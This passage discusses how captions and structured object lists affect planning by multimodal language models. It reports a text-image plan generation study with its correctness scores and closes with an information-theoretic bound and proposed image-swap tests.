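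Asking Qwen for a caption before the file improved its results. GPT-5.2 did about as well or better without one, so captions seem to help mainly when the model has trouble reading the image.

### Pictures, descriptions and lists

The form of a description also matters. In *Enhance Multimodal Consistency and Coherence for Text-Image Plan Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes illustrated instructions. A language model drafts a step, an image editor alters the previous illustration to match, and the language model revises the draft using the new picture. In the standard version, before revising, the language model extracts from the picture a short list of the objects, tools, action and goal.

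The researchers also tried revising from the picture itself and from a free description of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the correctness of GPT-4o's written plans, apparently out of 5.

| What GPT-4o used to revise each step | Cooking plans | wikiHow plans |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 4.40 | 4.36 |
| A free description | 4.63 | 4.60 |
| A structured list | 4.93 | 4.88 |
| Nothing (whole plan written at once) | 4.90 | 4.84 |

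According to Lu and colleagues, free descriptions were long and full of minor details, and with the raw picture the model tended to add its interpretation of the picture to the draft. The structured list avoided both problems. But in the last row, from their main comparison, GPT-4o wrote almost equally correct plans without any pictures. The list seems to have done more to keep the pictures from making the plans worse than to add useful information.

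That isn't surprising, because the system made the pictures from its own drafts, so they contain no facts about a real kitchen that the plan could have missed. The clear improvement was in the match between the words and the illustrations, which was the system's purpose. The result is weak evidence about planning from a photograph, which may show that the onions are already chopped.

### How a description moves the work into text

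A description can improve a plan because language models have been trained far more to reason from sentences than from visual tokens. A sentence such as "the onions in the blue bowl are whole" also states the one fact that matters. Planning then becomes an ordinary text task, and the photograph is redundant even if it stays in the prompt.

Whether the system as a whole uses the image depends on who wrote the description. If a person or a simulator wrote it, the model never had to see anything. If the model wrote it from the photograph, the photograph still determines the plan, but only through the description. Information theory puts a limit on this arrangement:

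I(image; plan | prompt) ≤ I(image; description | prompt)

Here *I* is the number of bits that two things share once the prompt is known. The plan can't reflect anything about the image that the description leaves out. If the description is only "two bowls of onions on the counter", the planner has to guess which one holds the chopped onions, however well it reasons. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on SCOPER's household tasks with captions than with pictures.

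Two swaps would show where the image has its effect. The first replaces the image and lets the model write a new description, which tests the whole system. The second replaces the image but keeps the old description, which tests whether the planner still uses the image directly. If only the first swap changes the plan, the image affects the plan only through the description.

Some aids keep the picture and make it easier to read, such as coordinates printed on puzzle boards or the illustrated examples in EmbodiedBench. MGSD goes further by using descriptions only during training, so that the model must then plan from the picture alone. However, it requires an exact description of every training scene. A simulator can produce these automatically, but photographs of real kitchens don't come with them.
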